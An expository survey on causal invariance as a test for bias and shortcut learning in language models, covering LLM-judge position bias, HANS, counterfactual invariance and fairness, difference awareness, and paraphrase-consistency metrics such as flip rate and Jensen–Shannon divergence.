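# Causal invariance as a test for bias in language models: consistency, counterexample pairs and invariant risk minimisation

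## Shortcuts, causes and what it means for a prediction to be invariant

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. People use these models to answer questions, write code, suggest diagnoses and grade the work of other models. A model is biased, in the statistical sense, when its output depends on features of the input that do not determine the right answer. Causal invariance is one test for this. Features that determine the answer should predict it in every dataset and under every harmless change of wording, but a feature that was only correlated with the answer in the training data can stop predicting it when the data change.

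A language model acting as a judge reads two answers to the same question and names the better one, which saves the cost of human graders. If it favours whichever answer comes first, its verdict depends partly on order, which has no bearing on quality. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how order affects current judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian within a common length budget, then showed every pair of summaries to four judge models in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they sometimes contradicted themselves by picking the same position both times. The rate ranged from 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Swapping two summaries cannot change which is better, so at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, and we can tell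 this without knowing the right answer. The summaries were close to paraphrases of each other, though, and the rates would probably be lower where one candidate is plainly better.

### Features that determine the answer and features that go with it

Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, sort the features of a training example into three groups. Some features do not help to predict the answer, and a capable model mostly ignores them. Causal features determine the answer. The rest, known as shortcuts, spurious features or dataset biases, predict the answer without determining it. Their example is the word "not" in a collection of reviews, which appears more often in negative reviews than in positive ones, although a sentence containing it can still be praise.

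A shortcut can be accurate on the training data and fail on new data. For example, if the better answer comes first in 70% of the training examples, a judge that always picks the first answer without reading any of them is right 70% of the time. On a new dataset where the better answer comes first in 40% of cases, the same judge is right only 40% of the time.

Du, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models*, put the point as a formula. Let X be a piece of text and Y the text that follows it, for instance a judging prompt and its verdict. Then

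P(Y|X) = P(f_S(X), g_B(X)|X)

Here f_S is the semantic relation, through which the meaning of X determines Y, and g_B is the biased relation, through which superficial properties of X are correlated with Y in a particular corpus. The notation is schematic, since f_S and g_B are both functions of X and the formula does not specify how they combine. It expresses the idea that only f_S stays the same in every corpus. Training rewards a model for matching P(Y|X) as a whole, so the model learns both relations, and the training signal does not distinguish between them.

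Zarei and colleagues found that the slot a judge favours depends on the layout of the prompt. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first slot by about 52 to 1 among the pairs on which it contradicted itself. With the article after them, it favoured the second by 3.6 to 1. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. Moving the article doesn't change the merits of the summaries, so f_S stays the same while g_B reverses. Du and colleagues suggest that g_B arises because people unconsciously believe the first option is better and this belief has shaped the text from which models learn, but that can hardly be the whole explanation if the favoured slot changes with the layout.

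### Environments and invariant causal prediction

The two layouts are examples of environments. An environment is a source of data or a context. The task is the same across environments, but the shortcuts may relate differently to the answer in each. The term comes from statistics, where *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned an old observation about causes into a method for finding them.

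The observation is this. Take a target Y and all of its direct causes, X_S. In each environment e,

Y^e = g(X_S^e, ε^e)

where ε is random noise, independent of the causes. The causes may take quite different values from one environment to the next, but the function g and the distribution of the noise stay the same. It follows that the distribution of Y, given its direct causes, is identical in every environment. If an experimenter interferes with any other variable in the system, the mechanism that produces Y from its causes goes on working as before. Leave out one of the direct causes, or substitute indirect ones, and this guarantee lapses.

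Peters and colleagues work backwards from invariance to causes. For each possible set of variables, they test whether the distribution of Y given that set is the same in all environments. They keep only the variables that appear in every set that passes. In one application, to yeast, the activity of one gene varied much more in cells where experimenters had knocked out other genes than in untouched cells, so its distribution alone was not invariant. Once they conditioned on the activity of a second gene, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a plausible cause.

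Two conditions limit the method, and both matter for language. First, nobody may interfere with the target itself. If one set of graders prefers brief answers and another prefers thorough ones, "better" means something different in the two datasets, and a judge's accuracy can fall even if it uses no shortcut. Second, the environments have to differ in the right respects. If they are all alike, many sets of variables pass the test, including shortcuts, and the method cannot single out the causes. Language adds another difficulty because a text is not a list of measured variables, so the features have to come from the model. Invariant risk minimisation, a later training method, addresses this problem.

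### Natural language inference, MNLI and HANS

Much of the research on shortcuts in text uses natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the standard dataset, MNLI, which has 433,000 sentence pairs. The premises come from ten genres of American English, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone conversations. For each premise, a paid worker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect.

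McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI were not doing inference at all. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right just by checking whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the same rule gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". They counted 2,158 training examples in MNLI that support this word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise only, and a model can handle these with a second shortcut based on negation.

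They then built a challenge set, HANS, from sentence templates. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the correct answer on half of the 30,000 examples and the wrong answer on the rest. BERT, then one of the best models available, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, BERT and three other models were almost always right on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on examples where the second sentence only swaps the subject and object of the first. Human volunteers also found HANS harder than MNLI, scoring 76%, but their errors were spread about equally across both halves, so the overlap rule probably did not cause them.

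Newer results are better, but still not good. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than BERT, on a mixture of tasks that included MNLI. It scored 84.3% on MNLI and 69.4% on HANS, where always answering "entailment" would score 50%.

MNLI also shows how hard it can be to find useful environments. Its genres look like natural candidates, and Williams and colleagues kept five of them out of the training data so that others could test models on unfamiliar material. Their best baseline scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones. The similar scores could mean that the model learned something invariant, but they could also come from a shortcut that works in every genre. Workers wrote their hypotheses to much the same instructions in every genre, and McCoy and colleagues conjecture that this way of collecting data is why counterexamples to the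 overlap rule are so scarce. If they are right, the genres differ in topic and style but share the shortcut, so an invariance test across them can't detect it. Researchers had to build a separate dataset to break the link between overlap and entailment.

### Statistical bias and social bias

In ordinary speech, bias means prejudice against a group of people. The statistical sense includes shortcuts unrelated to any social group, such as the order of two summaries or the overlap of two sentences. The two senses overlap when the shortcut is a social attribute. Du and colleagues give the opening "The physician hired the secretary because", which in a corpus is more often followed by "he was overwhelmed with clients" than by the same words with "she". The opening doesn't indicate the physician's sex. The model has learned a correlation between occupation and gender as a shortcut, and it reinforces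 a stereotype when it repeats that correlation.

A biased prediction can also be invariant. If a group attribute predicts an outcome in every dataset anyone has collected, because the same discrimination shaped them all, a test that compares datasets will not flag it.

### Shortcuts in large models

Models trained on trillions of words can still learn shortcuts of the MNLI kind. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models also learn to link sentence structure with subject matter. In the paper's opening illustration, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same sequence of parts of speech.

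The main experiment used OLMo-2, a family of open models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 21,606 factual statements in which each kind of fact (a person's occupation, a film's genre) had its own grammatical pattern. The models were then tested on the same kinds of fact, both in the familiar pattern and in one taken from another kind of fact. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 94% in the first case and 40% in the second. When key words were replaced with their opposites but the grammar was kept, all three sizes still gave the expected answer at least 90% of the time. With outright nonsense like the Paris example, they did so only 13% to 24% of the time, so that example is more extreme than the typical result. The experiment shows that even a large model will learn such a link if the data contain it.

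It is less certain that widely used models have already learned this shortcut. On a task of classifying the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69% when lightly reworded instructions followed patterns counted as familiar and 36% when they followed other patterns. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the data in question, and they tested no reasoning models. For each example, they also counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the pattern's original wording, and unfamiliar otherwise. Some of the gap would therefore appear in any model whose answers vary with rewording, even if it had not learned the shortcut.

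### Three kinds of pair

Most tests of invariance compare a model's answers to two related inputs. Researchers use three kinds of pair, which call for different readings.

A same-meaning pair is two inputs that differ only in wording or format, so the answer should not change. An example is two prompts that show the judge the same two summaries in opposite orders.

In an attribute-swap pair, the inputs differ in one named attribute. Two case notes might describe the same broken wrist, with a male patient in one and a female patient in the other. The recommended treatment should be the same because sex is irrelevant to a broken wrist, whereas it might be relevant to abdominal pain.

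The third kind, the counterexample pair, starts from the model's internal workings. A model turns each input into a hidden state, a vector of numbers that represents the input at a given layer. Du and colleagues, who search datasets for such pairs automatically, define them by two conditions:

S(H_i, H_j) > τ and Sim(Y_i, Y_j) < α

The hidden states H of the two inputs are more similar than some threshold τ, while the correct answers Y are less similar than a threshold α. The two sentences about the judge and the actor have different answers, since only one entails that the actor paid the judge, so they would qualify if a model gave them nearly the same hidden state. If the hidden states held what determines the answer, inputs with nearly identical states would have the same answer. The states must therefore share something else, quite possibly a shortcut. They could also be similar because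 the model cannot handle either input, so Du and colleagues require it to answer at least one of them correctly.

A same-meaning pair shows when a model is too sensitive and responds to a difference that does not matter, while a counterexample pair shows when it is not sensitive enough and misses a difference that does. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction for image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, and showed that one can replace the visible content of almost any picture without changing the network's outputs at all.

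People confuse reacting to an irrelevant feature with failing to react to a relevant one, partly because a single wrong answer can be an example of both. Suppose the judge wrongly picks the first of two answers. If it also picks the first when their order is reversed, and is then right, its preferred answer has changed with the order when it should not have. If it also picks the first in a different prompt, where the first answer is better, it has failed to react to the difference in quality. Jacobsen and colleagues make the general point that the error is the same and only the input chosen for comparison differs.

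The terminology is also confusing, because "counterfactual pair" is a common name for attribute-swap pairs, where the answer should usually stay the same, but some researchers use it for pairs where the answer must change. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *MedEinst*, which contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions in which a small edit to the decisive symptoms changes the correct diagnosis. GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis in 52% of the pairs whose first case it had got right. For *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) wrote 217 such pairs on maternal and child health by hand. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got the second case wrong in about 26% of the pairs whose first case they had got right, counting any wrong diagnosis, not just the old one. The failures in both studies are signs of too little sensitivity, but we can't tell which are counterexample pairs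 in the strict sense, because the studies examine only the models' answers and not their hidden states.

Too little sensitivity to changes in meaning is easy to overlook because it looks like stability. A model that gave the same answer to every input would pass any test made of same-meaning pairs. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models 50 programming problems and altered the wording. When they deleted 90% of the words but kept the function's name, the models still produced the standard solution about 85% of the time. When they changed the task itself, for example by swapping "max" for "min", only 54% of the programs departed from the standard solution, and that count includes broken programs. Making a model less sensitive to meaningless changes does not fix this problem. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*,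 Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took image classifiers that had been made robust to small meaningless changes and found small changes that altered what human labellers saw. The classifiers' answers stayed the same, as their robustness guaranteed.

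## Counterfactual invariance: the formal requirement and who decides what is irrelevant

If sex is irrelevant to the treatment of a broken wrist, a model should recommend the same treatment in both versions of the case notes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this kind of expectation into a definition. Let f be the model, X the text and Z an attribute that should not influence the answer. X(z) is the text we would have seen if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

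f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))

for all values z and z', apart from cases that have probability zero.

Peters and colleagues test for invariance across whole environments. Counterfactual invariance concerns two versions of a single text, so data from one environment can be enough to train for it. But an ordinary dataset holds only one of the two versions. For example, nobody has the notes the same doctor would have written if the man with the broken wrist had been a woman. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out which observable patterns the requirement implies in data where the second version is missing.

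### Splitting the text

They divide the text into three parts according to its causal links with Z and with the correct answer Y. The Z-free part is whatever Z does not affect. The Y-free part has no causal link to Y, though Z may affect it. The shared part has causal links to both.

Suppose a model reads a product review and predicts whether readers will vote it helpful (Y), and let Z be the reviewer's sentiment. The review's topic may be Z-free, meaning that sentiment doesn't affect it, and the choice between "great" and "bad" may be Y-free, meaning that it doesn't affect the votes. An enthusiastic reviewer might also write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Length and detail would then belong to the shared part, because sentiment affects them and they affect the votes. A model is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on the Z-free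 part, and this definition doesn't require anyone to assign particular words to the parts.

Models learn to rely on the Y-free part when Z and Y are correlated in the training data for some reason outside the text. One reason is confounding, where Z and Y have a common cause. For example, people who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and also more generous with their votes. Another is selection, where Z and Y both influence which texts enter the dataset. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will be correlated with high ratings in that dataset.

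### Which independence the requirement implies

If a model ignores everything that Z affects, its predictions should be statistically independent of Z, either over all the data or only among texts with the same label, depending on the causal structure of the data.

In the helpfulness example the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading. Suppose that product type is a common cause of sentiment and votes, and that there is no selection. The Z-free part and Z are then connected only through Y, which is an effect of both sides. Two causes of a common effect stay uncorrelated as long as we do not hold the effect fixed. So the Z-free part is independent of Z, and so are the predictions of an invariant model:

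f(X) ⊥ Z

where ⊥ means "is independent of".

Now let the label cause the text. A film reviewer has a rating in mind and writes a text to explain it, and the film's genre Z should not affect our guess at the rating. The Z-free part is an effect of Y. If genre and rating are correlated, the Z-free part will be correlated with genre too, but only by way of the rating. Among reviews with the same rating, that correlation disappears:

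f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

The same formula holds when the text causes the label and the correlation comes from selection. Suppose a site publishes negative reviews only if they have many helpful votes. Among published reviews, sentiment is then correlated with votes, and therefore with the useful content that earned them. Holding the votes fixed removes the correlation between sentiment and useful content. This case also requires the association to be what Veitch and colleagues call purely spurious, meaning that once we know Z and the Z-free part of the text, the rest of the text doesn't help predict Y. Without this assumption, holding the votes fixed would create a new correlation. For example, if enthusiasm made a review longer and the extra length earned it votes, that review probably had less useful content than another with equal votes.

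All three derivations also assume that the Z-free part and Z have no common cause of their own. If they do have one, training for independence discards more information than necessary.

### Why the wrong penalty can hurt

Veitch and colleagues train for independence by adding a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The marginal penalty compares the model's predictions for the two values of Z over all the data, and the conditional penalty compares them separately within each label.

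Suppose that 70% of the romances in a dataset have good ratings and only 30% of the horror films do. A model that predicts every rating correctly without using genre will predict "good" for 70% of the romances and 30% of the horror films. This gap makes the marginal penalty positive, which pushes training away from the correct model. The conditional penalty is zero, because films with the same rating get the same prediction in both genres.

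The experiments support this. In one, the researchers trained BERT to predict ratings from Amazon reviews and planted a shortcut by attaching meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". Here the label causes the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one. Swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also made the model less accurate. In another test, the model predicted whether a product had the tag "Clothing", and sentiment was the irrelevant attribute. The marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to a swap of positive and negative adjectives than it was with no penalty.

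Veitch and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether reviews were helpful, using data in which positive sentiment went with unhelpful reviews, then tested it on data where that correlation was reversed. Without a penalty, the model did worse than chance where the reversal was strongest. The marginal penalty, which is the right one in this case, gave the most stable accuracy across the test sets but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training data.

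### Passing the independence test is not enough

The independence condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give an example with two fair coins. Let Z be the first coin, and let Y be 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Y is independent of Z, yet turning over the first coin always changes Y. Similarly, if a medical model recommended a scan for men on even dates and for women on odd dates, both sexes would get scans at the same rate, but every patient would have received the opposite advice if they had been the other sex.

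They prove that, for a yes-or-no predictor that is not constant, no set of independence conditions puts a lower bound on how often the prediction would stay the same if Z changed. They also show that when all variables are discrete, invariant predictors can almost never use anything that Z affects. If Z affects every input, only a constant predictor is invariant.

Exact cancellation, as in the two-coin example, would be a surprising coincidence in nature, but it seems less surprising in a model trained to equalise averages, because cancellation is one way to lower the penalty.

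With text, an experimenter can often write the missing version and run the model on both. These attribute-swap pairs let the experimenter check the requirement one case at a time, which avoids the problem with averages. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but point out that good counterfactual texts are hard to obtain for many realistic tasks. A swapped text also only approximates X(z'), and research on fairness shows how much it can leave out.

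### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, had already proposed much the same requirement for decisions about people. A prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other observed attributes, U the unobserved background factors and Ŷ the prediction. Then, for every outcome y and every other value a' of the attribute,

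P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a'}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a' stands for a world in which A has the value a' and everything that A affects has changed accordingly. To compute the right-hand side, one infers U from what is known about the person, changes A, and recalculates the rest with a causal model. Fawkes and Evans prove that this definition is equivalent to that of Veitch and colleagues.

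Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to illustrate the role of knock-on effects. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars treats this group unfairly, because the same driver might have bought a car of another colour if their race had been different. In a linear version of the example, adding race to the model makes it fair, since the model can then adjust for the part of the colour preference that race explains. An attribute-swap pair that changed the driver's stated race but left the car red would not reveal the unfairness of the insurer's original model.

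It is often unclear how much else should change when the attribute changes. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of Bob, a Black defendant whom an algorithm rates as likely to reoffend. If Bob were White, he might have had White parents, who might have raised him in a different neighbourhood with different schools. Anthis and Veitch do not try to settle which version of Bob is the right comparison, and they find no established answer in the literature.

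The positive results of Anthis and Veitch extend the link between causal structure and statistics. When race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it labels the same share of each group high-risk (demographic parity). The claim that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness does not contradict Fawkes and Evans, because Anthis and Veitch assume that no causal effects cancel exactly.

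### Who decides what is irrelevant

These definitions set a requirement for the model once someone has chosen the irrelevant attribute, but they give no method for choosing it. Kusner and colleagues take the list of protected attributes as given, and Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge which associations are spurious in a particular application.

Correlations in the data are not enough to determine which features are irrelevant. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, demonstrates this with a toy grammar for sentences such as "The pizza turned out to be delicious". If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, although replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any sentence. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negated verb ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't delicious"),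 neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, but changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without knowledge of the task.

### Truth as invariance

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) makes a larger claim for invariance. Language models learn to produce probable text, but Lopez-Paz argues that probability is the wrong test of truth. Improbable things happen every day, as when somebody wins a lottery. A model also assigns high probability to a falsehood, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", if its training text repeats it often enough. We would come to believe this only if the radio, encyclopedias, teachers and friends all told us so.

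The alternative comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a fact is objective if it is invariant under all admissible transformations. In special relativity, an object's length depends on the observer's motion, so it is not objective in this sense, whereas the space-time interval between two events is the same for every observer. Nozick thought invariance explains the usual features of an objective fact: people can reach it from different angles, they can agree on it, and it holds whatever they believe.

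Lopez-Paz sketches how a language model could apply the idea when it answers a question. The model lists perspectives or nuisance factors that might change the answer, answers the question once under each, and then extracts what the answers have in common. Given a set of symptoms, it might answer as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers have no shared core, it should abstain. One could also fine-tune the model on the result. Unlike self-consistency, an established technique that takes a majority vote among repeated answers to one fixed prompt, this procedure varies the prompt. Lopez-Paz reports no experiments with it.

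The case against likelihood is persuasive, but invariance has similar weaknesses. An error that every encyclopedia copied from one source would pass the test, as would a bias present in every dataset. Agreement is convincing in the Berlin example because the sources are independent. Invariance can also discard a truth. If only the haematologist's answer names the right disease, the common core of the three answers will leave it out. Rare truths like this were part of the reason for distrusting likelihood. Lopez-Paz's partial reply is that the answers come with reasoning, so the model can examine where they diverge. But a check for invariance is not enough to decide which reasoning is better.

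Deciding which transformations are admissible is harder. Lopez-Paz accepts that there is no recipe and, following Nozick, describes a gradual process in which scientists revise their theories and their list of admissible transformations together as new facts come in. Lopez-Paz also quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, for whom isolating the relevant features of a problem is equivalent to defining the transformations that leave it essentially the same. If that is right, whoever chooses the transformations has already decided which features are relevant, and an invariance test can only check whether a model conforms to that decision.

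In physics, an experiment can expose a bad choice, whereas a language model that invents its own perspectives and compares its own answers receives no new facts. Lopez-Paz concedes that the contexts of one model are not independent sources, so they can reveal an answer that depends on framing but not an error that runs through the whole training corpus. Finding such an error would require other models, retrieved documents or experiments. The first step is also difficult, because the model has to distinguish nuisance factors, which should not change the answer, from relevant facts, which should, before it can use the results.

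### Features that are needed but not enough

The word "not" in a review is a standard example of a shortcut, but a reader who ignored it would misunderstand the review. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate such features from irrelevant ones with two probabilities. Let x_i be a feature of a text with label y, let X_−i be the rest of the text, and let Y(·) be the correct label after a change to the feature:

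PN = P(Y(X_i ≠ x_i) ≠ y | X_i = x_i, X_−i = x_−i, Y = y)

PS = P(Y(X_i = x_i) = y | X_i ≠ x_i, X_−i = x_−i, Y ≠ y)

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would change if we replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would change that label to y. The name of a film's director is irrelevant to sentiment because both probabilities are low when averaged over contexts. For "not", PN is often high and PS low. Word overlap has a similar pattern for entailment: HANS showed that it is insufficient, but replacing one of the shared words usually means the entailment no longer holds.

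An attribute-swap test makes no sense for a necessary feature, because replacing "not" with "also", for example, should change the prediction. The alternative is to keep the feature and vary the rest of the text, as HANS does with word overlap, but this introduces new features that may cause errors of their own. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and tested it on pairs with high overlap and no entailment. It scored 94% on such pairs from MNLI but 56% on those from HANS. The HANS pairs use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so unfamiliar grammar, rather than the overlap rule, probably caused some of the failures.

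Removing a necessary feature lowers the model's accuracy on the task. The researchers removed each feature by repeatedly editing the model's hidden states until a simple classifier could hardly detect it. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed word overlap, but barely fell when they removed a planted "!!" at the end of the hypothesis.

Counterfactual invariance has the same drawback whenever the shared part of the text is informative. The appendix to *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* gives an extreme case. Let Y and Z each be "yes" or "no", and let the text show only whether both are "yes". An invariant model must give the same prediction for every text, even though a text showing that both are "yes" guarantees that Y is "yes" in every environment.

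Joshi and colleagues think that necessary features are more common in language tasks than purely spurious ones. Negation in Veitch and colleagues' test on MNLI may be an example. They took the presence of a negation word as Z, and the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst. But making a model truly invariant to negation would be a mistake, because inserting "not" into a hypothesis often changes the correct label. Joshi and colleagues attribute similar gains from balanced training data to the model learning rare combinations better without becoming invariant to the feature, which may also explain the gain on MNLI.

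### When groups should get different answers

A parallel objection applies to social attributes, because equal treatment is sometimes wrong. The military draft in the United States has applied only to men, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assume equal treatment is right.

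They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Their first measure, DiffAware, is the share of correct answers in the half that calls for a distinction. The second, CtxtAware, is

A / (A + D + E)

where A counts the correct distinctions, and D and E count the distinctions that the model drew, in favour of one group or the other, where it should have drawn none. Guessing gives one third on both measures. The two models that did best on older fairness tests, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered DiffAware. For example, a model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it when told to be fair. The ten models in the study date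 from 2024.

Four of the sets concern facts, such as what the law allows. The other four depend on values, such as whether there should be an effort to recruit more Black Americans into an occupation where they are underrepresented. Someone who rejects affirmative action can reasonably reject the answer key, and Wang and colleagues invite users to pick only the sets that match their values.

This is consistent with the definition of counterfactual invariance, which applies only to attributes that should not matter, but it shows that no single list of irrelevant attributes works for every question. Which attributes are irrelevant has to be decided for each kind of input, so some newer training methods label pairs of prompts as invariant, dependent or agnostic.

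Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences themselves but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models decide whether group membership should matter before answering each question, using the four question sets that depend on values. This method gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. However, a model can raise that score by drawing distinctions everywhere, and the first-stage decisions suggest that some did. Llama 3 8B called for different treatment in at least 98.9% of the questions in every set, when the correct figure was 50%. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 97% of the questions on affirmative action and 11% of those on cultural appropriation. For nine of the ten models, the average split between different and equal treatment was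 more uneven than 80 to 20.

Supplying the correct first-stage decision barely changed the final answers in two of the four sets, so the models' answers there did not depend much on the judgement that was supposed to guide them. These results are a bad sign for any procedure in which a model chooses its own admissible transformations, but the test was harsh. The models had to reply with a single token, which left no room for reasoning, and they had to choose between "Liberty" and "Difference", terms from John Rawls's theory of justice, instead of answering a plain question about whether the group should matter.

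## Measuring whether a model answers the same question the same way

Invariance tests are least disputed when they use pairs of questions with the same meaning. Hardly anyone thinks an answer should depend on whether the user writes "What is 15% of 80?" or "How much is 15% of 80?", whereas people can disagree about whether sex should affect a diagnosis.

Consistency tests are older than today's language models. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a testing method that included invariance tests, in which an edit to the input should leave the prediction unchanged. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues presented ParaRel, a set of factual queries each phrased in several ways, and found that the language models of the time often gave different answers to different phrasings of the same query. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that trivial changes to a prompt's format could change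 accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

### How the test works

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 13 models, using four sets of questions with short, checkable answers. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems.

The researchers first had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase each question several times, with hints such as reordering the clauses or using a formal tone. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.

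The second step is to check that the versions mean the same. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the versions in each pair asked for exactly the same information, and a natural language inference model then had to classify each version as entailing the other. Entailment must hold in both directions because a paraphrase that drops a detail is still entailed by the original. "Ann sold 12 red apples" entails "Ann sold 12 apples", but the second sentence does not entail the first. The inference model was trained on MNLI, so it may have learned the word-overlap shortcut, which makes a human check valuable. Five annotators judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic filter on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

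The third step is to give the model every version. Faghih and colleagues had the models choose the most probable continuation each time, because models that sample their answers can give conflicting ones even when the wording stays the same. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent DeepSeek V4 Pro each of 285 prompts four times with identical wording, and its choice between two actions varied on about 35% of them.

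The last step is to compare the answers, and there are several ways to do so.

### Flip rate and consistency rate

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the model's answer changes. If a model answers 100 questions in two wordings each and gives different answers to 12 of them, its flip rate is 12%. With more than two wordings, researchers must choose which answers to compare. Faghih and colleagues compare the answer to the original question with the majority answer across the wordings, and call the share of disagreements the mismatch rate. This measure is lenient, since one odd answer out of nine doesn't change the majority.

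The semantic consistency rate is much stricter. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, define it as the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording:

SCR = (number of questions answered correctly in every wording) / (number of questions)

Faghih and colleagues report the same quantity under another name. Adding paraphrases can lower this rate but never raise it, so rates from studies that use different numbers of paraphrases are not comparable.

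### Changes in probability that flip no answer

A flip rate misses any change too small to alter the top answer. Suppose we ask a model whether a summary mentions an article's main finding. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with one wording and 0.6 with another. The answer is "yes" both times, so the flip rate is zero, even though the probability of "no" has risen from 0.1 to 0.4.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution P is from another distribution Q:

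D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln[P(t)/Q(t)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers t. In the example it is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226

In the other direction, from Q to P, it is 0.311. This asymmetry is awkward, because neither wording has a better claim to be the reference. The divergence is also infinite if Q gives zero probability to an answer that P allows. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

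JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P‖M) + ½ D_KL(Q‖M)

Here M gives "yes" 0.75 and "no" 0.25. The two divergences from M are 0.072 and 0.054, and their average is about 0.063. The measure ranges from zero, for identical distributions, to ln 2, or about 0.693. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers it because it is symmetric, bounded and numerically stable.

An answer can also flip with hardly any change in the probabilities. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the answer changes but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.0008. Reporting both the flip rate and the divergence therefore helps, though they may not describe quite the same behaviour. *Compared to What?* (2026), which uses paraphrases as a control group for other edits, calculates divergences from the model's next-token probabilities in a single run, but bases the flip rate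 on a majority vote over three runs. Researchers have also trained models to lower this divergence, but in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) the benefit did not carry over to unfamiliar wordings and tasks.

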